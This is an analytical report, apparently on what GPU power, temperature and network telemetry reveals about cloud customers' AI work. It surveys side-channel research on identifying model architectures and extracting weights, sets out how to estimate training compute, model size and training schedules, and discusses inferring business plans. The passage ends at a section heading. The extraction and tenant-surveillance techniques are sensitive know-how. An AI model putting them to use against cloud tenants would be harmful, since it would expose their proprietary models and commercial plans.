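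The researchers began with small translation models they had built, running on a laptop GPU. In the smallest model, power rose to about 6 watts while the encoder ran, then climbed in steps to about 20 watts as the decoder's output grew longer. Models with more layers drew more power and showed more steps. A convolutional network on the same GPU drew a steady 27.5 watts, with no pattern that distinguished its layers.

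The main experiments moved to an NVIDIA A40, a data-centre GPU. Each trace lasted 120 seconds at about seven readings a second, giving about 840 readings each of power and temperature. There were 100 traces of each model. A classifier was trained on 80% of them and tested on the other 20%, and this was repeated with five different splits.

The first group was nine models of the researchers' own, with 6 to 48 layers in each stack and 8 to 32 attention heads. The classifier always identified the number of heads correctly. It then identified the number of layers with 100% accuracy among models with 8 or 32 heads, and with 96.25% accuracy among the four with 16.

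The next experiment used eight public language models from four families: four sizes of T5, two of Meta's translation models, and one model each from the MarianMT and Google families. The classifier identified the right family in 95% of tests on the best of five splits and 89% on average. For eight public image models from Google, Apple, Meta and Microsoft, the figures were 91.25% and 84.75%. The averages are the better guide because the best split is partly luck. Chaudhuri and colleagues then used a second classifier to distinguish individual models within some of the families, and it was right every time.

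They also ran other programs on the GPU at the same time, to imitate a chip that several customers share. With matrix multiplication in the background, the classifier still identified the language family with 89.25% accuracy on average, about the same as without it. Three or four simultaneous processes reduced accuracy slightly. In a separate comparison of background programs, large matrix multiplications lowered accuracy by 4%.

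The experiments with shared chips matter because a GPU's power and temperature sensors measure the whole chip, even when it is divided among customers. A tenant who cannot read a neighbour's counters might therefore still detect the neighbour's work in these readings. In response to Chaudhuri and colleagues, NVIDIA said that telemetry should be off in security-sensitive uses of this kind.

### How far the Energon result reaches

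Energon used a closed-set test. Half the language models belonged to the T5 family, so a classifier that always answered "T5" would have scored 50%, which is the baseline for the 89% result. The perfect scores for attention heads are also limited to four T5 models, which have 8, 12, 16 and 32 heads, so the classifier only had to recognise which of the four was running. Given a model with 20 heads, it would still have chosen one of those four numbers. It may have distinguished the models by something other than their heads, since the T5 models with more heads are also larger and use more power.

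The models were small by current standards. Judging by their names, the largest have about 3 billion parameters, and the image models are smaller. Each ran on a single GPU, whereas operators often split a large commercial model across several, each of which would show only part of the work. The A40 results also may not hold on other types of GPU, since classifiers for telling training from inference often failed when Rahman and Tajdari moved them from a consumer card to a data-centre GPU.

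Conditions were also unusually steady, with the GPU cooling down between runs and starting each trace at 28°C. Chaudhuri and colleagues argue that this cooling would be unnecessary in practice because a server runs the same model continuously. But a server that has been busy for hours is already hot, so its temperature would not show the gradual climb that distinguished the models in the experiment. Its power draw might still distinguish them. Testing the method on a chip that is already warm and serving requests at irregular times would show how accurate it remains.

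The remaining difference is that Fleet Intelligence samples less often. At its fastest setting, it would record 120 power readings in a 120-second trace instead of 840, and at its default setting it would record two. Chaudhuri and colleagues did not test slower rates, but their classifier might work with far fewer readings if it relied mainly on average power and the load stayed constant.

The experiment is good evidence that someone with power and temperature readings can tell which of a few known models is running on a known type of GPU. An operator might use this to check whether a tenant is running a particular open model. The experiment is weak evidence that the same readings would reveal the layers of a private model.

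### Earlier methods and what has closed

The first demonstrations on GPUs used performance counters, which record events such as memory accesses. In *Rendered Insecure* (2018), researchers at the University of California, Riverside ran a spy program on the same GPU as another program. The spy could see only its own counters, but these changed when the two programs competed for the chip. The researchers found that a classifier could use these changes to infer details such as the number of neurons in a layer. NVIDIA told them that it would publish a patch to let administrators block ordinary users from reading the counters.

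*Leaky DNN* (2020) studied GPUs that switch rapidly between programs. Each switch causes delays that depend on what the other program was doing (Mohammadi, Hashemi and Mohammadi, *Securing Deep Learning Hardware*, 2025). A spy program used these delays to recover details of the model's architecture, including the dimensions of layers.

Both methods have become harder to use. Chaudhuri and colleagues report that newer GPUs often disable the detailed counters or reserve them for administrators, while ordinary users can still read power and temperature. The operator can still access counters that are closed to other tenants. Fleet Intelligence's profiling group includes broadly similar measurements, though the tool samples them slowly.

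*DeepTheft* also used a manufacturer's own power readings, but from a processor (CPU) rather than a GPU. Intel and AMD processors report their energy use to software, and Gao and colleagues read it about 1,000 times a second while the processor ran image-recognition models. They trained their system on 10,000 architectures and tested it on 1,152 others, with up to 152 layers. From a single trace of each model, it scored 99.75% on a measure based on edit distance and 99.60% on a combined measure of accuracy for the layers' settings.

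None of the 1,152 test architectures had appeared in training, but they came from the same well-known families as the training examples, so the result does not show how the system would handle a new type of layer. Even at 1,000 readings a second, Gao and colleagues could not see clear boundaries between layers and had to train a network to find them. The method that Maia and colleagues had developed for faster measurements did much worse on the same task.

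Gao and colleagues obtained the readings from inside a container, a standard package in which cloud customers run software. Operating systems had already restricted access to these readings after earlier research on the leak, but Docker, a popular container system, still allowed access in the version they tested. They told Docker's security team in July 2023, and the team prepared a fix. They also obtained the readings on one type of machine rented from Amazon's cloud. *DeepTheft* shows that a model can be reconstructed from energy readings supplied by a manufacturer's interface if they are frequent enough. But Gao and colleagues took readings 1,000 times as often as Fleet Intelligence does at its fastest setting, and from a different kind of chip.

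### Magnetic and radio measurements

The remaining experiments on architecture used separate sensors near the GPU, so a company that receives only usage telemetry has no comparable data. The experiments still show how much information the chip's physical activity contains before slow sampling removes most of it.

Maia and colleagues placed a three-dollar sensor within millimetres of the power cable and took 47,000 readings a second. They trained their classifiers on 500 networks and tested them on 64 others. They recovered the exact sequence of operations for 40 of the 64, and the average edit distance was 0.118. They also estimated the settings of convolutional layers with 96% to 97% accuracy.

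Most errors involved brief or rare operations. The classifier's "average pooling" predictions, for instance, were correct only 37% of the time. The method worked almost as well when Maia and colleagues trained it on one GPU and tested it on another of the same model. It was less reliable on types of GPU that were not in its training data, particularly older ones.

Xiao and colleagues' system, ModelSpy, uses an antenna that fits in a backpack to pick up a computer's radio emissions from several metres away. They tested it on 260 unfamiliar architectures and five consumer GPUs, normally with the antenna one metre from the machine. It labelled 97.6% of the moments in a trace with the right type of layer and estimated 94.0% of the layers' settings correctly.

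The 97.6% figure overstates how accurate the reconstructions were, because long layers fill most of a trace and a system can label nearly every moment correctly while still missing many short layers. The average edit distance was 0.14, or about one correction for every seven operations. For ResNet-101, a 101-layer image-recognition network, it was 0.20.

Distance and unfamiliar hardware or software reduced accuracy further. On one of the GPUs, ModelSpy labelled at least 86.7% of moments correctly at five metres but only 42.3% at seven. A wall of wood, glass or concrete made little difference. Accuracy averaged 70.5% when Xiao and colleagues trained the system on one generation of GPU and tested it on another. It fell from 97.1% to 66.9% when they trained the system on models running in PyTorch, an AI software library, and tested it on models running in TensorFlow, a rival library. Training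 on both libraries recovered most of the lost accuracy, so someone who can collect enough examples can largely overcome this kind of problem.

It is less clear how well reconstruction works for language models. Xiao and colleagues reconstructed versions of BERT, an early language model, with an average edit distance of 0.093. They also show visible structure in signals from newer models such as Llama, but do not report reconstructing them. They leave models that run on several GPUs for future work, because the antenna would receive all the chips' emissions at once. Separating those emissions would be harder still in a data centre, where thousands of accelerators sit close together.

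These results do not carry over to telemetry because its readings are too far apart. A ModelSpy recording lasted 0.12 seconds on average and contained about 1,200 readings after filtering. Even at Fleet Intelligence's fastest setting, the whole run could begin and end between two readings. Repeating the run would not reveal the layers unless the observer could also work out when in the run each reading was taken.

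### Why weights are harder to recover

Someone who knows a model's architecture can build a copy of it, but without the original's weights, the copy has to be trained before it can do anything. Maia and colleagues reconstructed seven image-recognition networks and trained the copies on the same data as the originals. The copy of ResNet-101 classified 91.9% of test images correctly, compared with 91.6% for the original. A competitor would usually lack the training data, and for a large model it would also have to pay for the training.

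Architecture has a large effect on a chip's power draw because it affects which operations the chip performs and for how long, while a weight has only a tiny effect because it changes just the numbers inside an operation. To detect the weight's effect, researchers use correlation power analysis, a technique borrowed from finding the secret keys of encryption devices. They guess a weight, calculate what the chip would store if the guess were right, and count how many binary digits would change. Going from 10110010 to 11011001, for example, changes five digits. Each change uses a little energy, so over many inputs the counts for the right guess should rise and fall with the measured power.

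In *Kraken* (2026), Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues used this technique on the tensor cores of a small NVIDIA computer for robots and similar devices. They held an electromagnetic probe directly over the exposed chip and took 20 billion readings a second. To make the task manageable, they chose inputs that were mostly zero, so that each result depended on a single weight. They recovered all 288 weights in the first layer of a two-layer network using on the order of 100,000 traces, while an earlier experiment by several of the same researchers had needed millions.

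Horvath and colleagues then tested a language model, Llama 3.2 1B, on a consumer GPU, with an antenna up to a metre away. The number of tokens (pieces of text) the model generated was clearly visible, because each one requires a separate pass through the network. Larger batches also took visibly longer. Evidence of the weights was much fainter. Measuring from a metre away through glass, the researchers tried to identify one weight from 5,106 possibilities, assuming they already knew seven others. After 2 million traces, the right value ranked first in one part of the model, fifth in another and twelfth in a third. The researchers say that exploiting this leak is not yet practical.

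The difficulty may be fundamental to the technique. In *ML Models Are Not Ciphers*, Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues (2026), three of whom had also worked on *Kraken*, simulated an observer with noise-free measurements to find how many traces it would take to recover a whole trained network. Recovering the exact weights of even a simple neural network could take more than 150,000 traces, while recovering a key of AES, a standard encryption method, took fewer than ten.

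Rounding is one reason a neural network's values are harder to recover from traces than an encryption key. Neural networks usually store numbers with limited precision, and the gaps between the numbers they can store widen as the numbers grow. In a common 16-bit format, the next number after 8 is 8.0078125. If the running total is 8, adding either 0.001 or 0.003 leaves it at 8, so an observer cannot tell which one the chip added. Encryption uses exact arithmetic, in which different keys produce different results.

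The other reason is that networks discard information. In encryption, a small change in the input alters everything that follows, so an observer has plenty of variation to work with. An image classifier, by contrast, has to give the same answer for many different pictures, so its later layers vary less from one input to the next. The technique needs variation to separate a right guess from a wrong one. Qaiss and colleagues found that realistic inputs helped more than the random ones earlier researchers had often used.

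An approximate copy is much easier to obtain, and it may be all a thief needs. With noise-free measurements, 5,000 traces were enough to make a working copy of a simple eight-layer network, and 20,000 were enough for VGG-11, which has 11 layers. But 200,000 were not enough for ResNet-18, which has 21 layers by the researchers' count. The number of traces needed grew exponentially with the number of layers, while the total number of weights seemed to matter little. A small amount of noise could multiply the number of traces needed by 100. With realistic noise, the first layer alone took more than 10 million traces.

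These figures apply to correlation power analysis, and a better technique could lower them. Horvath and colleagues also point out that a thief may not need all the weights. Many companies adapt an open model by training a small set of additional weights, and only those would be secret. But Qaiss and colleagues' review of earlier work found that researchers had extracted only a few weights, either from the first layers of small models or by assuming that the preceding weights were already known.

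Usage telemetry is much further from revealing weights than the laboratory measurements are. The chip in Horvath and colleagues' close-range experiment ran at 920 million cycles a second, so that many cycles would pass between readings taken once a second. The effect of a single weight lasts for only a few cycles. None of these studies suggests that Fleet Intelligence's readings could reveal weights. The more realistic concern is that they could reveal a model's overall size, which depends on totals rather than on individual layers.

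The table compares the experiments that recorded or simulated a physical signal.

| Study | Signal | Readings per second | Access needed | What the researchers recovered | Scale of model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chaudhuri and colleagues | GPU power and temperature, from NVIDIA's software | About 7 | Ordinary user account on the same GPU | Model family from a short list (89% average for language, 84.75% for images); then the individual model in some families | Up to about 3 billion parameters, on one GPU |
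| Gao and colleagues | CPU energy, from the manufacturer's interface | 1,000 | Software on the same machine | Layer sequence (99.75%) and layer settings (99.60%) of unfamiliar designs | Image models of up to 152 layers |
| Maia and colleagues | Magnetic field of the GPU's power cable | 47,000 | Sensor within millimetres of the cable | Exact sequence of operations for 40 of 64 networks | Up to 514 operations |
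| Xiao and colleagues | Radio emissions from the GPU | 8 million, reduced to 10,000 | Antenna within about six metres | Layer types (97.6% of moments) and layer settings (94.0%) | 2 to 152 layers, on one consumer GPU |
| Horvath and colleagues, close range | Electromagnetic field of the chip | 20 billion | Probe directly over the exposed chip | All 288 weights of one layer | Two-layer network |
| Horvath and colleagues, at a distance | Radio emissions from the GPU | 4 million | Antenna 25 to 100 centimetres away | Number of tokens; faint traces of single weights | Language model with about 1 billion parameters |
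| Qaiss and colleagues | Simulated power, without noise | Not applicable | Perfect measurements of the chip | Working approximations of the weights | Networks of 8 and 11 layers; failed at 21 |

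## Estimating model size and training schedule

Large models train on thousands of chips at once. An operator has records from all those chips, as does NVIDIA for clusters that run Fleet Intelligence, so either can work with totals. They can be confident about when a training run started and ended, how many chips it occupied and when it was interrupted. They can be less certain about the number of parameters and the amount of training data, because these estimates depend on assumptions about the customer's methods, and reasonable assumptions can give answers that differ by a factor of three or more.

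### From chips and days to computation

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, often has to estimate how much computation went into training the models in its database. One method in its *Estimation* multiplies the number of chips, the training time, each chip's peak arithmetic rate and the share of that peak the chips achieved.

Suppose telemetry shows 8,192 chips at work for 60 days, or 5,184,000 seconds. Each has a peak of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, roughly that of an NVIDIA H100 using 16-bit numbers. If the chips averaged 40% of their peak, the run performed

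8,192 × 10¹⁵ × 0.40 × 5,184,000 ≈ 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP

This is above the EU AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, and would be as long as the chips averaged more than about 24% of their peak throughput.

The number of chips and the duration come straight from the records. The share of peak is less certain; Epoch AI gives 30% to 50% as typical for large training runs. An observer with readings of tensor-core activity can closely approximate this share, but GPU utilization is not a substitute. In *Empirical Measurements of AI Training Power Demand on a GPU-Accelerated Node*, Latif, Newkirk and colleagues (2024) trained a 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 on a machine with eight H100s, and GPU utilization averaged 93%. Using 93% instead of 40% in the example would more than double the estimated computation.

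Power is also a poor guide to the amount of arithmetic. *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models* (Newkirk, Fernandez and colleagues, 2025) predicted the energy use of eight-GPU machines from the computation in each training step, with an average error of about 11%. Estimating computation from power is much harder because power levels off as the chips approach full use. In the paper's formula, doubling the computation of a large job adds less than 1% to the machine's power. Two of the runs analysed trained the same 70-billion-parameter model with the same computation per machine in each step, yet one averaged 5.9 kilowatts per machine and the other 7.7.

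Power draw helps an outsider estimate how many chips are working. Latif and colleagues' machine drew a median of 7.92 kilowatts while training Llama 2 and 1.86 kilowatts when idle. The example's 8,192 chips would fill 1,024 such machines and draw about 8.1 megawatts during training. An outsider who divided this total by the manufacturer's rating of 10.2 kilowatts per machine would count only about 6,400 chips.

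Telemetry removes the largest source of error in public estimates, since an operator already knows its own customers' chip counts and training times. Epoch AI labels its figure for GPT-4 "speculative", meaning it could be wrong by a factor of 31 in either direction, because the chip count and training time came from secondhand reports. When the main unknown is the share of peak performance the chips achieved, Epoch AI puts the error at no more than a factor of three.

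### From computation to parameters

For most language models, a simple formula connects computation to size:

*C* = 6 × *N* × *D*

Here *C* is the training computation in FLOP, *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of tokens in the training data, counting repeats. The forward pass uses 2 FLOP per parameter per token, one for a multiplication and one for an addition. The backward pass uses twice as many, or 4, for a total of 6.

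An estimate of *C* isn't enough to work out both the parameter count *N* and the number of training tokens *D*, so the observer has to assume a ratio between them. A common starting point is 20 tokens per parameter, which research on Chinchilla, a 2022 model, suggested was the best use of a fixed amount of computation. Many developers now train on far more data per parameter, because a smaller model trained for longer is cheaper to run.

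If *D* = 20*N*, then *C* = 120*N*², and the model in the example has about 376 billion parameters and 7.5 trillion training tokens. If *D* = 200*N*, then *C* = 1,200*N*², and the model has about 119 billion parameters and 24 trillion tokens. A tenfold change in the assumed ratio of tokens to parameters changes the estimated model size by a factor of about 3.2, the square root of ten.

Mixture-of-experts models contain many sub-networks, called experts, and use only a few of them for each token. For these models, *N* in the formula must be the number of active parameters, those used for a given token. The total number of parameters may be many times larger.

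Epoch AI's data on open models show how inaccurate the method's estimates can be. The four models below needed almost the same amount of computation, so an observer would have estimated nearly the same size for each. The last two columns show the results of applying the formula to Epoch AI's computation figures.

| Model | Training computation (FLOP) | Actual parameters | Tokens per active parameter | Estimate at 20 tokens per parameter | Estimate at 200 tokens per parameter |
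|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-180B | 3.8 × 10²⁴ | 180 billion | 19 | 178 billion | 56 billion |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 3.5 × 10²⁴ | 33 billion | 554 | 171 billion | 54 billion |
| Hunyuan-Large | 3.5 × 10²⁴ | 390 billion (52 billion active) | 135 | 171 billion | 54 billion |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.4 × 10²⁴ | 670 billion (37 billion active) | 400 | 168 billion | 53 billion |

The models' actual total parameter counts range from 33 billion to 670 billion. Only Falcon-180B's total is close to either estimate, because its developers used almost exactly the Chinchilla ratio. The estimate that assumes 200 tokens per parameter is close to Hunyuan-Large's active parameter count but leaves out the model's other 340 billion parameters.

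The assumed ratio of training tokens to parameters also has to be updated as training practice changes. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the amount of data per active parameter in open models has grown about 3.1-fold a year since 2022, and by August 2025 recent models had 20 times the Chinchilla ratio, or about 400 tokens per parameter. If the customer in the example had followed DeepSeek-V3's proportions, the model would have about 84 billion active parameters and 1.5 trillion in total, but its compute telemetry would be the same as that of an ordinary model with 376 billion parameters.

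### What memory use adds

Memory use is evidence of a model's total size, since even inactive experts have to be stored. Training commonly takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter. The weight takes 2 bytes and its gradient takes another 2. The remaining 12 hold a more precise copy of the weight and two running averages that guide its adjustment. At this rate, a model with 376 billion parameters needs about 6.0 terabytes, and one with 119 billion needs about 1.9.

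If each of the 8,192 chips had 80 gigabytes of memory, the cluster would have about 655 terabytes, enough for either model size. But the cluster normally holds many copies of the model, each working on part of the batch. If an observer knows that 64 chips hold each copy, the limit is much tighter. Those 64 chips have 5.1 terabytes, enough for at most 320 billion parameters, which rules out the 376 billion estimate.

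This limit can fail too, because some training software divides the 12 extra bytes among the copies instead of repeating them in each one. A copy then needs little more than 4 bytes per parameter, and the larger model fits easily. To rely on the limit, the observer would have to know which method the customer used.

Memory readings can't set a minimum size, because the intermediate results of the forward pass take up space and software often reserves more memory than it needs. The amount of data the program writes when it saves a checkpoint could set one. A checkpoint contains the weights and sometimes the extra values, so it takes about 2 to 14 bytes per parameter. A 3-terabyte checkpoint would therefore mean the model has between about 210 billion and 1.5 trillion parameters, which would rule out the 119-billion estimate.

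### Number formats and reinforcement learning

The calculation also depends on the format in which the chip stores its numbers. Recent accelerators can perform about twice as many operations per second with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, so the same tensor-core activity would mean about twice the computation if the customer used 8-bit numbers. The uncertainty can be larger with older chips. For MedBERT, a medical language model trained on a single V100, Epoch AI notes that the unreported format could change the estimate by a factor of four. Fleet Intelligence reports tensor-core activity by number format, so its recipients may not have to guess the format, but someone with only billing records would.

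An observer who applies *C* = 6*ND* to a whole period of reinforcement learning will count computation that never went into training steps. In this method, used in the later stages of training, the model writes many answers, a program or another model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Writing a token takes only a forward pass, which is a third of the arithmetic needed to train on it. Chips also achieve a much lower share of their peak arithmetic rate while the model writes, because the work is usually limited by memory bandwidth.

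The table shows how much each of these changes would alter the estimate for the example.

| Change to the example | Parameters at 20 tokens each | Parameters at 200 tokens each |
|---|---|---|
| None | 376 billion | 119 billion |
| Chips averaged 30% of peak | 326 billion | 103 billion |
| Chips averaged 50% of peak | 421 billion | 133 billion |
| 8-bit numbers doubled the peak rate | 532 billion | 168 billion |
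| Half the computation went into writing answers | 266 billion | 84 billion |

Errors in the compute estimate have a limited effect because the estimated model size depends on the square root of compute. Uncertainty about the ratio of training data to parameters usually matters more.

The formula *C* = 6*ND* can also underestimate the computation for long texts, because it leaves out the work a transformer does to compare each token with the others. Newkirk and colleagues estimate this extra work, as a fraction of 6*ND*, by dividing the length of the text in tokens by roughly six times the width of the layers. For layers 16,384 numbers wide, texts of 8,192 tokens add about 8% to the computation, and texts of 131,072 tokens would more than double it.

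Researchers working for regulators face the same difficulties. The Joint Research Centre's *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, produced for the European Commission, covers hardware-based and parameter-based estimates. It identifies complex architectures as a problem and calls for standardised methods.

### The swing of each training step

Readings over time can show how the customer divided the run into steps. *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier et al., 2025), by engineers at Microsoft, OpenAI and NVIDIA, provides the clearest evidence from large commercial clusters. It reports power readings from a large training job on H100 machines. The chips draw close to their rated power while they calculate, and can fall close to idle power while they exchange results. This cycle may take less than a second or tens of seconds, depending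 on the job. Most of the variation in power was at frequencies between 0.2 and 3 Hz.

Because the chips work in step, their power swings add up. *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) estimates that each H100 changes the load at the grid connection by about 667 watts if it alternates between full and idle power. The 8,192 chips in the example would together change it by about 5.5 megawatts.

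If the power readings show a 10-second cycle, the 60-day run contained 518,400 steps of about 3.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP each. Dividing the training data by the number of steps gives a batch size of about 14.5 million tokens for the 376-billion-parameter model and 46 million for the 119-billion-parameter model. The step length doesn't help the observer choose between the two model sizes unless they also know something about the batch size.

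Fleet Intelligence could capture a 10-second cycle only at one of its faster settings. The cycle also varies somewhat from step to step, and *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (2025) models it as a signal that varies around one main frequency, with heavy computation filling 55% to 80% of each cycle. Some jobs also have a faster fluctuation of 5 to 30 Hz within the high-power part of the cycle, according to *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* (2026). An observer who mistook one of these shorter cycles for a full step would underestimate the batch size.

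Comparing machines helps avoid such mistakes. Newkirk and colleagues examined power readings taken every two seconds while eight machines trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. Sometimes a single machine's power dropped, probably because it was waiting for results from elsewhere. At other times all eight dropped together, which the researchers attribute to synchronisation and memory access. Training a small image-recognition network on similar machines drew steady power, so the absence of dips does not rule out training.

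Inference also makes a chip's power vary. *Exploration of LLM Workload Reliability based on di/dt Effects and Voltage Droops* (Jiang, Garrigus and colleagues, 2026) reports swings of 50 to 150 watts on a single A100 running language models with 27 and 32 billion parameters, with power sampled about 40 times a second. It also reports oscillations millions of times a second, but these were simulated and are far too fast for telemetry to capture.

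The difference between training and inference appears when an observer adds up the power draw of many chips. If 8,192 chips each varied by 100 watts at the same moments, their total would vary by about 820 kilowatts. If they varied independently, most of the changes would cancel out and the total would typically vary by about 9 kilowatts. This fits with Uptime Institute's *Handling AI power fluctuations at the root cause* (2026), which reports that inference does not produce the repeated facility-scale fluctuations seen in training. Bulk inference may be an exception, since Kimpson and colleagues warn that it can run in step across many chips.

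The power swing is becoming a less reliable sign of training, and a newer cluster with steady power could still be training a model. Large regular swings can damage generators and destabilise the electricity grid, so operators have started to smooth them. NVIDIA's GB200 chips can hold power above a set minimum. In a simulation by Choukse and colleagues, a minimum of 90% of rated power increased a job's energy use by 10.5%, and power could still vary by about 20% of the rating. Oracle's *A Tiny GPU Heartbeat for Smoothing AI Power Spikes* describes software that the company has used on real training jobs.

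### Checkpoints, failures and the end of a run

Checkpoint pauses usually occur less often than the dips between steps. Programs save checkpoints at regular intervals, as Choukse and colleagues explain, so an observer can look for evenly spaced pauses that coincide with heavy traffic to storage.

One power reading a minute could easily miss a short pause, but the running energy total would still reflect it. If a chip normally draws 650 watts and spends 20 seconds of a minute at 100 watts, its average for that minute falls to about 467 watts.

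Failures are easier to notice because when one chip stops responding, the rest have to wait. An observer can distinguish a stalled program from one that has ended because a GPU draws more power with a waiting program than with no program loaded. Lei and colleagues note that some jobs also leave their GPUs at the lower power level at the start, for example while downloading a large model. The observer can also check memory use, which falls when a program ends and rises when it loads again.

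After a failure, the program usually resumes from its last checkpoint and repeats the work done since then. The repeated work makes the estimate of training data slightly too high. If the customer saved a checkpoint every two hours, each failure would erase an hour of work on average. Fifty failures in 60 days would waste about 50 hours, or 3.5% of the run.

Changes in the customer's settings can also affect the power readings. Latif and colleagues trained the same image-recognition network twice with different batch sizes. With 512 images per batch, the machine drew a median of 4.68 kilowatts and took more than 26 hours. With 4,096, it drew 6.26 kilowatts and took about five hours. If power rose like this partway through a run while the number of chips stayed the same, an observer could tell that something had changed but couldn't be sure what, because longer texts, a different way of dividing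 the work or a new stage of training might also change the power draw. A move to reinforcement learning would probably be easier to recognise, since inference would start to alternate with training.

When a training run ends, power and memory use fall on all the chips at about the same time. A serious failure looks the same at first, so the observer has to wait to see whether the program returns or the chips start on something else. The end date can be commercially valuable because a finished model may soon become a product. Even slow telemetry is enough to find that date. Latif and colleagues sampled power once a minute, Fleet Intelligence's default rate, and their records show how long each run lasted and how much power it drew, though not its individual steps.

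Telemetry cannot show in advance when a run will end. Epoch AI estimates that runs longer than about nine months make poor economic sense, because a developer who started later could use better chips and methods. For a run that has lasted 60 days so far, this estimate sets only a loose upper limit on total length.

### Reconstructing a job from network traffic

An operator can also learn how a customer has divided a model among its chips. *LLMPrism* (Jiang, Ren and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that does this without the customer's help. Researchers from the Chinese University of Hong Kong and Huawei Cloud built it to find the causes of slow training on a platform with many tenants. The tenants generally keep their settings private, so the operator knows which machines each one rents but not how many jobs it runs or how those jobs work.

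LLMPrism uses records from the network switches that connect the machines. For each data transfer, called a flow, the switches record the time, source, destination, size and duration. They do not need to record the contents of the transfer. Fleet Intelligence does not provide these records, but an operator can collect them from its own network.

LLMPrism first works out which GPUs belong to the same job. It puts two GPUs in the same group if they exchange data over the network, then merges groups that share a GPU. Data that moves within a machine never reaches the switches, so a single job may appear as several groups. LLMPrism therefore joins groups that occupy exactly the same set of machines.

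LLMPrism then identifies how the GPUs share the work. In data parallelism, each copy of the model processes part of the batch, and the copies exchange corrections to the weights at the end of the step, in large transfers of several sizes. In pipeline parallelism, different GPUs hold successive layers of one copy and pass intermediate results along throughout the step, in small transfers of equal size. LLMPrism finds the long gaps between steps, then counts the different transfer sizes between each pair of GPUs within each step. If a pair uses only one size, it is probably part of a pipeline.

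Missing or repeated network records can cause mistakes, which LLMPrism fixes by comparing pairs of GPUs. If GPU A exchanges corrections with B, and B does so with C, then A and C must belong to the same data-parallel group. LLMPrism then marks the end of each exchange of corrections as the end of a training step, which gives a timeline for every GPU.

Jiang and colleagues tested these stages separately. From one minute of traffic, LLMPrism found 19 training jobs among 2,880 GPUs, and the tenants helped confirm the result. In five other tests, each using one minute of traffic from a 1,024-GPU job, it correctly classified every communicating pair as data-parallel or pipeline. Without the correction for faulty records, it classified 96% of the pairs correctly. On another 1,024-GPU job, the reconstructed timeline was within 0.3% of the one recorded by profiling software inside the job.

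The tests covered only internal tenants, because the researchers could not obtain other customers' settings to check the answers. Five jobs are also too few to show how often the method fails on unusual software. The method would miss a job that fits on one machine, because it produces no traffic between machines, and would mistake two jobs that use exactly the same machines for one. Still, LLMPrism had been running on the platform for about six months when the researchers described it, serving hundreds of internal users and partner companies.

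Network records could make the size estimate more precise by showing how many chips hold each copy of a model, a figure required for the memory calculation. The volume of corrections that the copies exchange also grows with the number of parameters being trained. Jiang and colleagues did not try to estimate a model's size from this volume, so the accuracy of such an estimate is unknown.

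## What usage patterns disclose about a customer's business

Records that are too coarse to show individual layers of a model can still reveal a customer's plans, demand, spending and choice of suppliers. Minute-by-minute readings are more than enough for this, and billing records are sometimes sufficient. Interpreting the records is harder, because companies with very different plans can use their chips in the same way.

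The inferences below about releases, users, idle chips and suppliers are based on reasoning about how AI companies work, so they have no accuracy figures like those for the classifiers in earlier sections. The relevant documented cases come from contracts, internal documents and published code.

### A coming release

Suppose the 60-day run on 8,192 chips ends, and over the next month the same customer rents 3,000 more chips and uses them for inference. The customer has probably finished a model and is about to sell access to it. The chips have to be in place before launch, so the operator may notice the preparations before the public hears of the product. A competitor with the same information could bring forward its own launch or cut its prices.

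The end of a training run is weak evidence by itself that a release is near. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it about seven months later, in March 2023. A run may also end because it failed, or it may produce a model meant only for internal use. Extra inference may come from a new product, but it may also come from growth in an existing one, work moved from another cloud, or chips generating answers for reinforcement learning.

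The end of a large training run and a later rise in inference capacity are more informative together than separately. In a made-up example, 30 of every 100 large runs lead to a release within two months. Inference capacity rises before 24 of those releases, and also after 21 of the other 70 runs. When both signs appear, the chance of a release is therefore 24 in 45, or about 53%. That is well above the 30% suggested by the end of the run alone, but an observer who predicted a release every time both signs appeared would still be wrong nearly half the time.

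Operators often have better evidence than telemetry, because large customers discuss their future needs with them. The US Federal Trade Commission's *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) examined Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. According to the report, one cloud company's internal documents described its partnership as a "multi-year crystal ball" for what AI infrastructure would need. The company learned about future needs from its customer's plans for computing capacity, which it saw through the partnership rather than in telemetry.

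### Users' regions and growth

People send most of their requests while they are awake, so the load on the chips that serve them usually rises and falls once a day. If the load is lowest at 09:00 Universal Time every day, many of the users may be in eastern North America, where it is then about four or five in the morning. The load on weekends helps distinguish office software from entertainment, and a drop on a public holiday can point to a particular country.

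Users are harder to locate when they are spread across several regions. A service might have equal numbers of users in New York and Paris, which are six hours apart. If each group's load follows a smooth daily wave, the two add up to a single wave that peaks halfway between them, as if all the users lived in the middle of the Atlantic. The only hint of two groups is that the swing between peak and trough is about 29% smaller than it would be if everyone lived in one time zone. Real daily loads are less smooth, which gives an observer more information.

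The load may also reveal little about where users live. A company can send requests to whichever data centre has free chips, so a site in Finland may be serving users in Brazil. Some customers run bulk jobs during quiet hours, and automated agents may run all night.

An observer can estimate growth by comparing the same hours in different weeks, which removes the daily cycle. If a customer's inference chips used 100 megawatt-hours in one week and 130 in a similar week a month later, the energy spent on serving users rose by 30%. The number of users may have changed by a different amount, because a larger model or longer answers would raise energy use with no new users, and more efficient software could hide real growth. If the energy per request halved, the number of requests could double without changing the total.

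Cloud companies can sometimes see demand more directly. FTC staff found that at least one of those in the study received its partner's customer counts and looked at weekly revenue trends. Investors care about such figures. *Microsoft sued by shareholders over Azure slowdown and AI spending* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that a Michigan pension fund accuses Microsoft of concealing slower growth at Azure, its cloud business, before the company's market value fell by $357 billion in January. The suit shows how much money can depend on early knowledge of demand, though it doesn't involve telemetry.

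### Idle reserved chips

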